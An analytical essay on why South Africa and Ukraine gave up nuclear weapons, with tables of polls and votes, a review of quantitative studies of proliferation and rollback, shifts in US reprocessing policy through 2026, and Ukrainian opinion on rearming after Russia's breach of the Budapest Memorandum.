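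The Rada passed the declaration on 16 July by 355 votes to 4. Voters had chosen the deputies that March in the Rada's first competitive elections, so there is good reason to think the vote reflected public opinion. But the deputies were voting on the whole declaration, which was mainly about Ukraine's right to govern itself. Pifer, in a forum with colleagues, notes that the Rada adopted the non-nuclear commitment without much serious discussion.

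The drafters had their own reason for wanting the weapons gone. Moscow commanded the nuclear forces in Ukraine directly, bypassing the republic's government. Vasylenko later told the Financial Times that Ukraine could not be fully independent as a nuclear power, because technology and control systems would tie its force to Russia's. A month after the declaration, Ukraine's diplomats tried to join the NPT, partly to remind other countries that Ukraine existed, but Moscow blocked the attempt.

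Sinovets and Budjeryn give Chernobyl and the wish for independence equal weight as motives for the pledge. In her dissertation, Budjeryn puts independence first and says that the humanitarian feeling Chernobyl had inspired soon faded without producing a movement against nuclear weapons. The second view fits the later record better. Many of the politicians who had renounced the weapons to escape Moscow's control became reluctant to hand them over once Russia seemed threatening, as Budjeryn also wrote for Euromaidan Press. If horror at Chernobyl had been their main motive, a dispute with Russia would have given them little reason to change their minds. Chernobyl made the pledge popular and easy to pass, but the drafters more likely proposed it to advance their plan for independence.

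### Reassuring the West in 1991

The Rada declared independence on 24 August 1991, and by September its members were less willing to give up the weapons. Volodymyr Filenko, a democratic deputy, told the Guardian that most deputies opposed sending them to Russia. He feared Russia, which had recently raised territorial claims. Many Communist deputies also wanted the weapons to stay, because they hoped a joint nuclear force would keep Ukraine tied to Moscow.

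Yet on 24 October 1991 the Rada issued a statement reaffirming that Ukraine would give up nuclear weapons and join the NPT. Budjeryn explains that it was meant to calm Western governments. James Baker had decided to withhold diplomatic recognition until each republic gave assurances about nuclear control. John Major, the British prime minister, had given a similar reply to Ukraine's request for recognition.

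The statement was also more complicated than the 1990 pledge. It described the weapons as temporarily on Ukrainian soil and under the control of the former Soviet authorities, but claimed that Ukraine had a right to prevent their use. Ukraine would negotiate the destruction of the weapons covered by START I first and deal with the rest separately. An early draft had no such stages and simply promised that Ukraine would join the NPT once the weapons were gone.

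On 1 December 1991 about 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine supported independence in a referendum. The ballot did not mention nuclear weapons, but the result gave Ukraine's leaders an overwhelming mandate for independence, and foreign governments would not fully accept the new state unless it agreed to disarm. Washington recognised Ukraine on 25 December, after Kravchuk had signed an agreement to join the NPT. Public support for independence was therefore an indirect cause of the promises to disarm that Ukraine's leaders made in 1991.

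### What Ukrainians thought in 1993 and 1994

Several observers reported that Ukrainian support for keeping the weapons grew as relations with Russia worsened. In *The Ukrainian Nuclear Weapons Debate*, a brief from the British military academy at Sandhurst, Dunn (1993) judged in April 1993 that the debate in Kyiv was moving away from disarmament. In *Proliferation and Nonproliferation in Ukraine*, written for the US Army War College, Blank (1994) reported that during 1993 both the public and the political elite became strongly inclined to keep the weapons.

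Blank's evidence for the part of this claim about the public is weak. He gives no poll figures and treats the conditions that the Rada attached to START I in November 1993 as proof of strong public support. This assumes that the deputies shared the public's views, but the best available polls suggest that they were more worried about national security than the people who elected them.

| Date | Who voted or answered | What they were asked | Result |
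|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Rada | To adopt the declaration of sovereignty, with its non-nuclear pledge | 355 for, 4 against |
| December 1991 | Voters | Whether they supported independence | About 90 per cent for |
| Mid-1994 | Poll respondents | Whether Ukraine should arm itself with nuclear weapons | 30 per cent for, 50 per cent for non-nuclear status, 20 per cent undecided |
| Autumn 1994 | Poll respondents | Whether to keep the weapons or remove them | 29 per cent keep, 42 per cent remove, 29 per cent undecided |
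| November 1994 | Rada | To join the NPT | 301 for, 8 against |

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology carried out both polls and republished the results in 2024, without sample sizes. Among people with an opinion, about six in ten favoured disarmament in each poll. Overall support was eight points lower at the end of 1994 than in the middle of the year, mostly because more people were undecided. The wording had also changed, and removing the weapons may have sounded less attractive than being a non-nuclear state, because removal meant sending them to Russia.

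Sinovets and Budjeryn put the highest support for keeping the weapons before 2014 at 33 per cent, in 1994. Support may have risen during 1993, but nothing in these figures suggests that a majority ever wanted a nuclear Ukraine in those years. The regions also differed less than Ukraine's politics would suggest. Support for keeping the weapons ranged from about 25 to 35 per cent across the regions, and support for non-nuclear status from 45 to 55 per cent, although Blank described a country split between a nationalist west and north and a more Russian east and south.

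In a 1994 poll, only 5 per cent of Ukrainians put nuclear weapons among the problems that worried them most. The economy was collapsing, and most people had more immediate concerns. When politicians expect so few voters to care about a subject, they can largely do as they think best.

The institute suggests another reason for the public's relaxed attitude. Until 2014, between 80 and 90 per cent of Ukrainians had a positive view of Russia, and some may have expected Russia to protect them. If so, the politicians behind the 1990 pledge supported disarmament because they wanted to get away from Moscow, while many ordinary people may have felt safe giving up the weapons because they trusted Russians. Anton Hrushetskyi, the institute's director, warns against calling these people naive on the basis of what happened later.

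Leonid Kuchma's career shows how little the issue constrained a popular politician. The Independent reported in July 1993 that Kuchma, then Kravchuk's prime minister, was among those who wanted Ukraine to declare itself a nuclear power on certain conditions. Kravchuk said he firmly believed Ukraine was non-nuclear and would never change his mind. A year later Kuchma, the candidate with the more pro-nuclear record, defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election. Four months after that he persuaded the Rada to join the NPT, and he went on to complete the disarmament.

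Kravchuk also cited foreign pressure when he asked the Rada to drop its conditions. On 3 February 1994, according to Reuters, he told deputies that Ukraine had to join the NPT or face international isolation and ruin. Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, objected that the January agreement with Russia and the United States broke the terms the Rada had set. The deputies gave way on START I that day and on the NPT in November. By November, 97 per cent of the deputies who voted favoured joining, but only 42 per cent of the public wanted the weapons removed.

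Public opinion allowed Ukraine to disarm, since most people with a view agreed with disarmament and few cared enough to resist it. The polls were taken too late to show what people thought before the main decisions, because Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994 and the first warheads left in March. Some respondents may have accepted what their government had already agreed. Elected deputies, whose votes also express popular will, had a clearer influence in 1993, when they delayed disarmament and demanded more in return for it.

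### South Africa and the struggle against apartheid

South Africa's government kept its bombs secret, so the public could not debate them. But after the Soviet Union found the Kalahari test site in 1977, many people abroad suspected that Pretoria was working on a bomb. Opponents of apartheid campaigned against the suspected weapons program, and in 1979 they founded the World Campaign against Military and Nuclear Collaboration with South Africa, based in Oslo and led by the exiled South African Abdul Minty.

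The campaigners urged governments and companies to stop supplying South Africa with weapons and nuclear technology. The UN Security Council had already banned arms sales to the country in November 1977 and told states not to help it develop nuclear weapons. These measures may have made the programme slower and more expensive, but they did not persuade the government to abandon it. Stumpf thought nuclear isolation had pushed the government towards the bomb.

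The wider struggle against apartheid put far more pressure on the government. Black townships rose in revolt in 1984, and the government declared a state of emergency the next year. In the summer of 1985 foreign banks began refusing to renew their loans. In October 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto, after a long campaign by students, churches and civil rights groups. This pressure helped convince many National Party leaders that apartheid could not last.

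Popular pressure was an indirect cause of South Africa's disarmament, through de Klerk's reforms. He wanted to end the country's isolation, and Blank, writing the year after the announcement, thought the government had realised that suspicion about its nuclear plans made other countries doubt that the reforms were sincere. Without mass resistance and sanctions, de Klerk would have had much less need to restore the country's standing, and the weapons would have been less of an obstacle.

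Pressure over apartheid was also intense in 1985 and 1986, but P. W. Botha kept the weapons. By late 1989 South Africa also had peace in Angola and a new president, F. W. de Klerk. The struggle against apartheid helps explain why de Klerk wanted to please the outside world, but not why he thought the country could safely do without the bombs.

Most people in the anti-apartheid struggle were demanding the vote and had no way of knowing that the bombs existed. Their pressure could have led to a different decision, since a government that expected to lose power might have hidden the bombs, sold the uranium abroad or kept the weapons as a last resort.

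In a whites-only referendum in March 1992, about 69 per cent voted to continue de Klerk's negotiations for a new constitution. Technicians had finished dismantling the bombs nine months earlier, but de Klerk did not tell voters about them until a year after the referendum.

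## What comparisons of many states show about giving up the bomb

South Africa and Ukraine changed in so many ways at once that neither case can show which change mattered most. Political scientists have therefore compared them with other states that explored, built or held nuclear weapons. More cases provide more variation, but scholars disagree about which states to include.

### How many states have tried

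Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (A summary on the co-publisher's website gives 16 programmes instead of 17.) The ten are today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa, but not Ukraine.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, listed only 21 states with programmes up to 2002. They dated each programme from when the country's top leader authorised it to when a leader ended it. For states that admitted nothing, they used the year in which nuclear activity rose noticeably. By this rule, South Africa's programme ran from 1971 to 1990. They left out Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors it needed for plutonium, and Ukraine because no Ukrainian leader authorised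 a programme. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, counted states that had possessed the bomb however they got it, so he included Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan among those that gave it up. His list also has more countries that tried to get the bomb and stopped, such as Canada, Italy and Switzerland.

These definitions affect how common restraint appears to be. Mehta found in *Deproliferation Dynamics* that nearly three times as many states had stopped nuclear weapons activity since 1945 as had continued it. On Jo and Gartzke's stricter list, 11 states had stopped by 2002 and 10 had not. The 11 include Germany and Japan, whose programmes ended with their defeat in 1945. Most of the additional cases in the longer lists are states that looked into the bomb and went no further, which is much easier than giving up a finished weapon.

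### Sagan's three models

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) provides the usual framework for explaining these choices. At the time, most scholars and officials thought that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat and otherwise do without it. Sagan called this the security model and added two others. In the domestic politics model, nuclear scientists, military officers and politicians promote the bomb because it serves their careers, budgets or parties. In the norms model, governments treat having the bomb, or refusing it, as a symbol of what kind of country they lead. The table applies each model to the two cases.

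| Model | Why a state would give up the bomb | South Africa | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The threat fades, or a stronger state offers protection | Disarms when the Cubans leave Angola and the Cold War ends | Disarms if it does not fear Russia or trusts Western assurances |
| Domestic politics | The weapons' supporters at home lose influence | Disarms when a new president overrules the agencies that built the bombs | Disarms easily, because no Ukrainian agency had made the warheads |
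| Norms | Other countries come to treat the bomb as a disgrace | Disarms to stop being an outcast | Disarms to win acceptance as a new state |

All three models fit South Africa reasonably well, so it is a poor case for choosing between them. Ukraine is more useful because the security model explains it less well. Defenders of the model argued that Ukrainians did not see Russia as a military threat and that American assurances made the weapons less necessary. Polls support the first point for the public, but many deputies in the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, feared Russia, and the assurances offered no defence against it. The Rada did become more attached to the weapons as that fear grew in 1993, as the model predicts, but it then voted to give them up even though the fear remained.

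Sagan's best example of the domestic politics model is India, which tested a device in 1974, ten years after its rival China. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a few advisers and scientists, and the defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days beforehand. Her government was unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. So the public can reward a leader for building a bomb as well as for refusing one. But Sagan admitted that nobody had a developed theory of when the bomb's supporters win. Without such a theory, the model can explain almost any decision after the event.

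He saw a similar weakness in the security model. Scholars often start from a decision and work backwards to a threat, or the loss of one, that they assume caused it. They also rely on statements by leaders who want their choices to look like service to the nation. De Klerk made such a statement in his 1993 speech, when he said that peace in Angola had made the deterrent unnecessary.

### Long and Grillot on leaders' beliefs

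Long and Grillot (2000), in *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies*, compared South Africa and Ukraine. They argued that leaders in both countries wanted security, but their beliefs about who they were shaped how they sought it. South Africa's white leaders saw their country as part of the West and, from the late 1940s, hoped the West would protect it. When the West distanced itself, they built bombs to force it to help. When the Cold War ended, they concluded that bombs and apartheid would keep them out of the West, so they gave up both. Ukraine's leaders believed that belonging to the Western community would guarantee their country's survival and that the West would more readily accept a Ukraine without nuclear weapons.

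Long and Grillot rejected two explanations based on domestic politics. Etel Solingen's theory was that coalitions favouring foreign trade and investment give up the bomb to protect their access to markets, loans and technology, while inward-looking coalitions want to keep it. Long and Grillot replied that white South Africans hardly discussed the bomb and that business took no part in the decision. They also rejected the explanation that democracy makes states more peaceful, pointing out that most nuclear powers were democracies and many dictatorships had no nuclear weapons.

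Their account explains why South Africa aimed its nuclear strategy at Washington, which a simple security model does not. It explains less well why the country later gave up its bombs. They themselves say that South Africa's Western identity stayed the same while it built the bombs and while it destroyed them. The change came from the end of the Cold War and from what leaders then expected the West to do, and a supporter of the security model could accept most of that.

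Another difficulty is that Britain and France are Western and have kept their weapons. A Western identity led to disarmament only where Western governments made disarmament a condition of acceptance, as they did with Ukraine. Ukraine's identity was also in dispute, since it had pledged neutrality in 1990 and many Communist deputies wanted to stay close to Russia. Long and Grillot are probably right that ideas affected what leaders thought the weapons were worth, but identity alone does not predict whether a state will disarm.

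### What the statistical studies measured

Most quantitative studies are about why states seek the bomb. Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to nuclear weapons into three stages (exploring, pursuing and acquiring) and estimated how likely a state was to enter each one. They linked the spread of weapons to economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy. These findings support the security model and, in part, Solingen's argument about trade. But states that start a programme because of a particular condition may not stop when that condition disappears.

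Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, modelled pursuit, acquisition and reversal together. They found that states with more nuclear know-how and equipment were more likely to build weapons and also more likely to stop, because they could restart easily. South Africa, which kept its uranium and its engineers, fits this finding, but Ukraine, which could not make warheads, does not. They also found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged states from starting programmes but made those that already had them less likely to reverse, perhaps because the rules deter all but the most determined governments from starting.

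Petrovics (2021), in the working paper *The Right Tool for the Job*, asked what other governments can do about an existing weapons programme. The paper covers 1945 to 2012 and counts a rollback when a state with a weapons programme cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants in a given year, and an expansion when it built new plants or enlarged old ones. Each of the 954 observations covers one country in one year. The plants shrank in about 77 of them and grew in about 140. The table shows how often each outcome followed when a state had or had not faced a given policy.

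| Policy the state faced | Country-years with the policy | Rollback without → with it | Expansion without → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 208 | 9.1% → 6.3% | 14.4% → 16.4% |
| Explicit military threat | 26 | 8.1% → 7.7% | 14.4% → 23.1% |
| Militarised dispute | 706 | 6.5% → 8.6% | 10.5% → 16.2% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 401 | 5.1% → 12.2% | 14.1% → 15.5% |
| Limited defence agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 234 | 6.3% → 13.7% | 14.9% → 14.1% |
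| Foreign aid | 323 | 9.2% → 5.9% | 15.7% → 12.7% |

Petrovics concluded that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires. The figures for military threats are very weak evidence for this, because 23 per cent of 26 country-years is only six.

Petrovics also ran a regression that took account of all the policies together, the period and each state's past behaviour. In it, a nuclear cooperation agreement multiplied the odds of rollback by about 1.8, which would raise a 5 per cent chance in a given year to nearly 9 per cent. The effect of a limited defence agreement was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for nuclear sanctions was too imprecise to support the paper's suggestion that they may be worse than doing nothing, because the true effect could have been anything from nearly halving the odds of rollback to tripling them.

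Militarised disputes had the largest effect on rollback, multiplying its odds by about 2.8, and they also multiplied the odds of expansion by 1.9. Petrovics fairly describes force as volatile, but by this measure it produced more rollback than any kind of cooperation. Disputes are a crude measure of force, though. States faced them in three-quarters of the country-years, so most cannot have been attacks on nuclear plants like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

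Other research makes it harder to treat these associations as causes. Mehta also found that political and military rewards made reversal more likely and that sanctions and force might make it less likely, but argued that governments tend to threaten the states that want the bomb most. Those states would be the least likely to stop anyway, so coercion may look less effective than it is. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that states receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they felt threatened. Both results could be true, since an agreement might tempt a state without a programme and give a state that already has one something to lose. A government that has already decided to stop may also find it easier to get an agreement.

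### Why the two cases fit the data badly

Petrovics's list of states counts the closing of enrichment plants as rollback, which is very different from surrendering warheads. The United States has 19 years of rollback, more than any other country, although it has kept thousands of weapons. South Africa has four years. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up every warhead on their soil but have zero years, because they had no enrichment plants to close. The study therefore provides evidence about slowing a programme but little evidence about giving up an arsenal.

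Only four states have given up finished weapons, and South Africa is the only one that built its own. The other three inherited theirs from the Soviet Union in the same month and negotiated with the United States and Russia, so they are hardly independent cases. With so few examples and so many possible causes, no regression could separate the effects on South Africa of peace in Angola, a new leader and the end of the Cold War, which all came within about a year.

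Another problem with studying only states that disarmed is that a condition they share may also be present in states that kept their weapons. In *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, Egeland compared the four states that disarmed with states that abandoned weapons programmes, and with the campaigns against landmines and the British slave trade. He concluded that stigma, the treatment of a weapon or practice as shameful, is necessary for giving it up. Successful cases can test this claim, since a single success without stigma would disprove it. But nuclear weapons have carried some stigma everywhere for decades, including in the countries that still have them, so its presence does not explain why South Africa disarmed and Israel did not.

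Egeland also asked how closely the past cases resemble today's nuclear powers. He defines a hard case as a state that dismantles its whole arsenal even though an industry depends on it and public culture values it. South Africa had such an industry, but secrecy had kept the bomb out of public culture. Ukraine had some of both from its Soviet past, but it lacked a complete weapons industry and held the arsenal for only a few years. No state has yet met all three conditions.

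Secrecy makes lists of nuclear weapons programmes uncertain. Jo and Gartzke acknowledge that there is little clear information on undeclared programmes, and they give two different starting years, 1948 and 1953, for Yugoslavia's. Until de Klerk's speech in March 1993, nobody outside South Africa could have listed its six bombs with confidence. The lists may still omit governments that stopped smaller programmes and kept quiet. Such gaps would make restraint look rarer than it has been, and they would hide the cases in which the public had the least say.

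### Which explanations survive

In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) put 31 proposed causes of the spread of nuclear weapons through tougher tests. He checked whether each cause still mattered when he changed the other factors in the model, and whether it helped to predict cases the model had not seen. Fewer than half explained the spread of weapons well, and even fewer helped to predict it. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agreed that most quantitative studies have these faults. There are fewer cases of disarmament than of proliferation, so claims about why states disarm deserve even more caution.

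The threat a state faces has held up better than most other explanations of its nuclear choices. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compared several countries and found that Sagan's alternatives cannot replace the security model. Because a threat can lead to different choices depending on a state's position, Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, recorded each state's strength relative to its enemies and its protection from allies as well as the threat it faced. These factors help explain Ukraine's disarmament, since it was threatened but too weak and too poor to build a deterrent before Russia could respond. In South Africa, the fading threat in Angola made it safe for de Klerk to disarm, though it did not oblige him to.

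Alliances help explain why many states never built a bomb. South Korea, for example, joined the NPT in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection, according to Jo and Gartzke. Neither South Africa nor Ukraine had such an ally, so alliances cannot explain why they disarmed. Ukraine gave up its weapons after failing to get a defence commitment.

The evidence that sanctions end existing nuclear programmes is weak. Robichaud suggests in Asterisk that they may work better as a warning to states that have not started one. Trade and investment probably mattered to de Klerk, who wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and to Ukraine's leaders, who needed Western aid. Regime type explains much less, because a government elected only by whites disarmed South Africa and a new democracy disarmed Ukraine.

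A change of leader is a more promising explanation. In *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, a chapter of a later book, Mehta argues that it affects how well rewards and threats work. South Africa fits this argument, since P. W. Botha kept the bombs despite heavy pressure and de Klerk moved to get rid of them within weeks of taking office. In Ukraine, Kuchma's election changed little because his predecessor, Kravchuk, had already agreed to send the warheads away.

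Norms and identity seem to have influenced what leaders in both countries wanted, but researchers have not found a good way to separate their influence from that of the benefits of a good reputation. A government that joins the NPT because it wants to be respectable will behave much like one that joins because respectable countries get loans.

The evidence that public pressure led states to give up the bomb is strongest for those that stopped before they had one. Egeland describes mass protests in West Germany, fierce public debate in Switzerland and a large anti-nuclear movement in Sweden, which ended its programme in the late 1960s while the Soviet Union was building up its own arsenal. These countries debated the bomb openly while they still had none, and their voters could punish the government. Among states that gave up finished weapons, Kazakhstan comes closest to this pattern, but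 its mass movement opposed Soviet nuclear tests and had already stopped them there before the country inherited any warheads.

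## Which of the decisions lasted

A government that gives up a technology may later want it back if the need it once met returns. How hard the decision is to reverse depends partly on its legal form. An American president can cancel a predecessor's policy in a day, but repealing a law takes a vote in Congress, and leaving the NPT takes three months' notice. A country can also restart the technology faster if it kept engineers, plants and stocks of material. Other governments may be able to punish a reversal severely, for example by cutting off aid or reactor fuel.

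By December 2026 the US government had reversed its policy on reprocessing, but no company had built a plant. Ukraine was still a non-nuclear state, although most Ukrainians polled had said they wanted the weapons back. South Africa had shown no interest in rebuilding its bombs.

### Three presidents and reprocessing, 1993 to 2009

In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium and would not itself reprocess spent fuel for power or for weapons. He promised to respect existing arrangements with western Europe and Japan, so allies that were already reprocessing continued. Companies in the United States could still apply for a licence to reprocess, but uranium cost about $10 a pound that year and none of them wanted one.

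A 1994 decision did more to reduce US capability. At the administration's request, Congress ended the Integral Fast Reactor, an Idaho project that combined a fast reactor with pyroprocessing. But the Idaho laboratory kept its pyroprocessing equipment to treat the reactor's spent fuel. Oklo has adapted that process for its planned recycling plant in Tennessee, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment*.

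President George W. Bush took the opposite course from Clinton. In February 2006 his administration launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, under which a few supplier countries would lease reactor fuel to others and take it back after use. The customers would agree not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel themselves, and the United States would build its own reprocessing plants and fast reactors. Carter had hoped to discourage reprocessing abroad by abstaining from it, while Bush's officials hoped to do so by offering other countries a service that made their own plants unnecessary.

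Several companies wrote to the government to express interest, and the NRC began preparing rules for recycling plants. But Congress gave the partnership much less money than Bush requested, and in 2007 a National Academies panel advised against moving so soon to commercial-scale plants. In June 2009, under President Obama, the Department of Energy cancelled the environmental review because it was no longer pursuing commercial reprocessing in the United States. The international part of the partnership continued under another name.

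The NRC suspended work on its reprocessing rules in 2016. When it ended that work in 2021, it did not expect to review an application for another 10 to 20 years. In December 2022, Oklo began talks with the NRC about a recycling plant.

### Executive Order 14302 and what has followed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which made it federal policy to get more out of nuclear fuel "through recycling, reprocessing, and reinvigorating the commercial sector" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave the energy secretary 240 days to recommend a national policy on spent fuel. The secretary also had to study how to move fuel to a government-owned, company-run reprocessing plant. The order lets the secretary support new fuel plants with purchase contracts and guarantees, whereas Reagan had only asked for a study of government purchases.

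Trump also changed the plan for plutonium left over from the weapons programme. After cancelling its MOX plant in 2018, the Department of Energy had decided to dilute this plutonium and bury it in New Mexico. Trump told the department to stop and to offer the plutonium to companies as fuel for advanced reactors. The department invited applications on 21 October 2025, according to The Steady State's *Plutonium Giveaway Another Rash Step*. This plutonium is already separated, so it needs no reprocessing.

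The order made an exception for South Carolina, where the government stores much of the surplus plutonium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, the government is legally obliged to remove about 9.5 tonnes from the state and began shipping some to New Mexico in December 2022. The plutonium might now leave by another route, but the government still has to remove it. Trump could reverse a general policy by signing an order, but he had to respect a commitment that a state could enforce in court.

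Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for thirty years, objects in his Steady State article that the new reactors are unproven, and that holding large stocks of plutonium in the hope that they will work is "wishful thinking at best". He adds that other countries with nuclear ambitions are watching. Leggett and colleagues, whose 2026 report argues for recycling, think the American example has little effect, because other nuclear-weapon states have reprocessed regardless. They have, but Carter was mainly trying to influence countries that had not started. Power Magazine reports that Leggett, the report's lead author, works for Oklo and is designing its recycling plant, which gives Leggett a commercial interest in the policy the report recommends.

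So far the government has mostly produced plans, grants and agreements. The report Trump ordered was due in mid-January 2026, and the Department of Energy had not published it by April. In February the department split more than $19 million among five recycling companies. That is 2 to 4 per cent of what Leggett and colleagues expect a single pyroprocessing plant to cost.

The department has gone further with its plan for campuses that would house the whole fuel cycle. By November 2026 it had signed memoranda of understanding with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis. Utah has proposed a corridor of about 300 square miles in Tooele County and hopes to start some operations in 2027. But a memorandum of understanding does not oblige anyone to build, and the department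 says only that the campuses "could support" reprocessing, among other activities.

No company had a licence for a commercial reprocessing plant, or had built one, by December 2026. By April that year, Oklo had started preparing its site in Tennessee and finished preliminary talks with the NRC, which was checking whether the company was ready to apply for a licence. Curio, another American company, aims to have a plant by the mid-2030s that could handle 4,000 tonnes a year, about twice what all the country's reactors discharge. Shine, which makes medical isotopes, wants a pilot plant for 100 tonnes a year in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Shine, Newcleo join up to close nuclear fuel cycle* (2026). A bill in Congress would make it easier to license plants that never isolate pure plutonium. A Senate committee approved it in October 2025, but the full Senate had not voted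 on it by April.

These companies have to guess how long the policy will last. Trump's order depends on Congress for money, and like most executive orders it gives nobody a right to sue the government. Allied-General found in the 1980s that official encouragement was worth little without such a right. Since 1993 federal policy has twice turned against reprocessing and twice back in favour of it, and no company has reprocessed any commercial fuel in that time. Whether one does so now depends mainly on whether a plant would be profitable.

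### Russia breaks the Budapest promises

At the end of February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, and in March Russia annexed it. Russia had promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine asked for the consultations its diplomats had won in the memorandum's final clause. The foreign ministers of Ukraine, the United States and Britain met in Paris on 5 March. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, was in the city but did not attend. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea.

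Russian leaders offered two defences. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. Lavrov later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Neither defence holds up, because a change of government does not cancel a country's agreements, and Yeltsin had signed separate clauses on borders and on the use of force.

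Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) blames the memorandum's lack of any means of enforcement and complains that the guarantors failed to act. The second complaint is a little unfair to the United States and Britain, which consulted as they had promised. They also imposed sanctions on Russia and, after 2022, sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, neither of which the memorandum required. But this help was a poor substitute for the promise Ukrainians had hoped for, one that would prevent an invasion.

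In 2023 Bill Clinton said he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. On 5 December 2026, the memorandum's 32nd anniversary, he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had every right to expect the other signatories to do the same, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026). The same day, Ukraine's foreign ministry called for more support and for a judgment against Russia in The Hague, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported.

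The breach also gives other governments with weapons to give up good reason to insist on more than assurances. Budjeryn and Umland (2021) argue in *Damage Control* that it undermined the reasoning behind the NPT. The three powers responsible for administering the treaty gave a country assurances in return for joining it, and one of them then attacked that country.

Ukraine has remained a non-nuclear member of the NPT despite Russia's attacks in 2014 and 2022, although it had prepared legal grounds for leaving. When the Rada approved joining the treaty in 1994, it stated that it would regard the use of force against Ukraine's borders by a nuclear state as exceptional circumstances that threatened the country's supreme interests. This wording is almost the same as the treaty's condition for withdrawal. In March 2014 some deputies introduced a bill to leave, but the Rada did not pass it. Five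 days before the 2022 invasion, President Zelensky said in Munich that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994.

### Public support for a Ukrainian bomb

In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or a strong alliance. The same day he denied that Ukraine was building nuclear weapons, while the German newspaper Bild quoted an unnamed Ukrainian official who suggested that it might, according to Rubryka's *Ukrainian citizens generally support return of nuclear weapons* (2024). That December the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked 2,000 people, in three different ways, whether Ukraine should restore its nuclear weapons.

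| Condition | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| Ukraine loses Western support but has the resources to hold out until the weapons are ready | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Ukraine loses Western support and faces sanctions | 46% | 44% | 10% |

The first and third results come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians support restoring country's nuclear arsenal* (2024), and the second from Gwara Media's *73% of Ukrainians support idea of restoring Ukraine's nuclear weapons*. In mid-1994, only 30 per cent wanted the weapons. Regional differences were modest. Euromaidan Press' *Majority of Ukrainians support nuclear weapons restoration, new poll shows* (2024) puts support at 77 per cent in the west and 61 per cent in the east.

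The answers in the top row express a wish more than support for a policy, because the question leaves out what the weapons would cost. Anton Hrushetskyi, the institute's director, called the answers "an emotional manifestation" and took them as a sign of the need for reliable security guarantees. A poll from November 2024 supports that reading. *Nuclear weapons better than NATO, Ukrainians now think* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that when the New Europe Center, a Kyiv think tank, asked Ukrainians to choose the best guarantee of their security, 31.3 per cent chose developing nuclear weapons, slightly more than chose NATO membership. Even at that low point in Ukrainians' trust of the West, more than two-thirds did not choose nuclear weapons.

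A more recent survey tested how much the quality of a guarantee matters. In Hrushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, the institute described a deal in which Ukraine would hand the rest of the eastern Donbas region to Russia in return for Western security guarantees. Each respondent heard one of three versions:

- When the question did not say what the guarantees were, 33 per cent would accept the deal and 61 per cent ruled it out.
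- When the guarantees would come only after Ukrainian troops had left, and the United States would not send troops, protect the skies or give weapons free, 19 per cent would accept.
- When Western troops would deploy first, with a duty to repel any new attack, 42 per cent would accept.

Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, so the margin of error is about seven points, but the gap between 19 and 42 per cent is much too large to be chance. Many Ukrainians now value a promise only if foreign soldiers are already there to carry it out.

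Meduza's *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to be covered by Britain’s nuclear umbrella* (2026) reports that he supported the idea in an interview with The Telegraph on 6 December 2026, because nobody in Ukraine now trusted "just paper". The NPT allows this, and most NATO members already rely on another country's nuclear weapons. It would give Ukraine much of what it wants from a bomb without having to build one, but Britain would have to accept the risk of a nuclear war over Ukraine, while Bush and Clinton would not accept even a treaty to defend it.

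### What stands in the way of rearming

Leaving the NPT would be easier for Ukraine than making a nuclear weapon. It still cannot make weapons material, and its only plutonium is inside spent fuel, which IAEA inspectors monitor. Russia has occupied the country's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, since March 2022. Ukraine would have to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant in secret while Russia was regularly bombing its factories.

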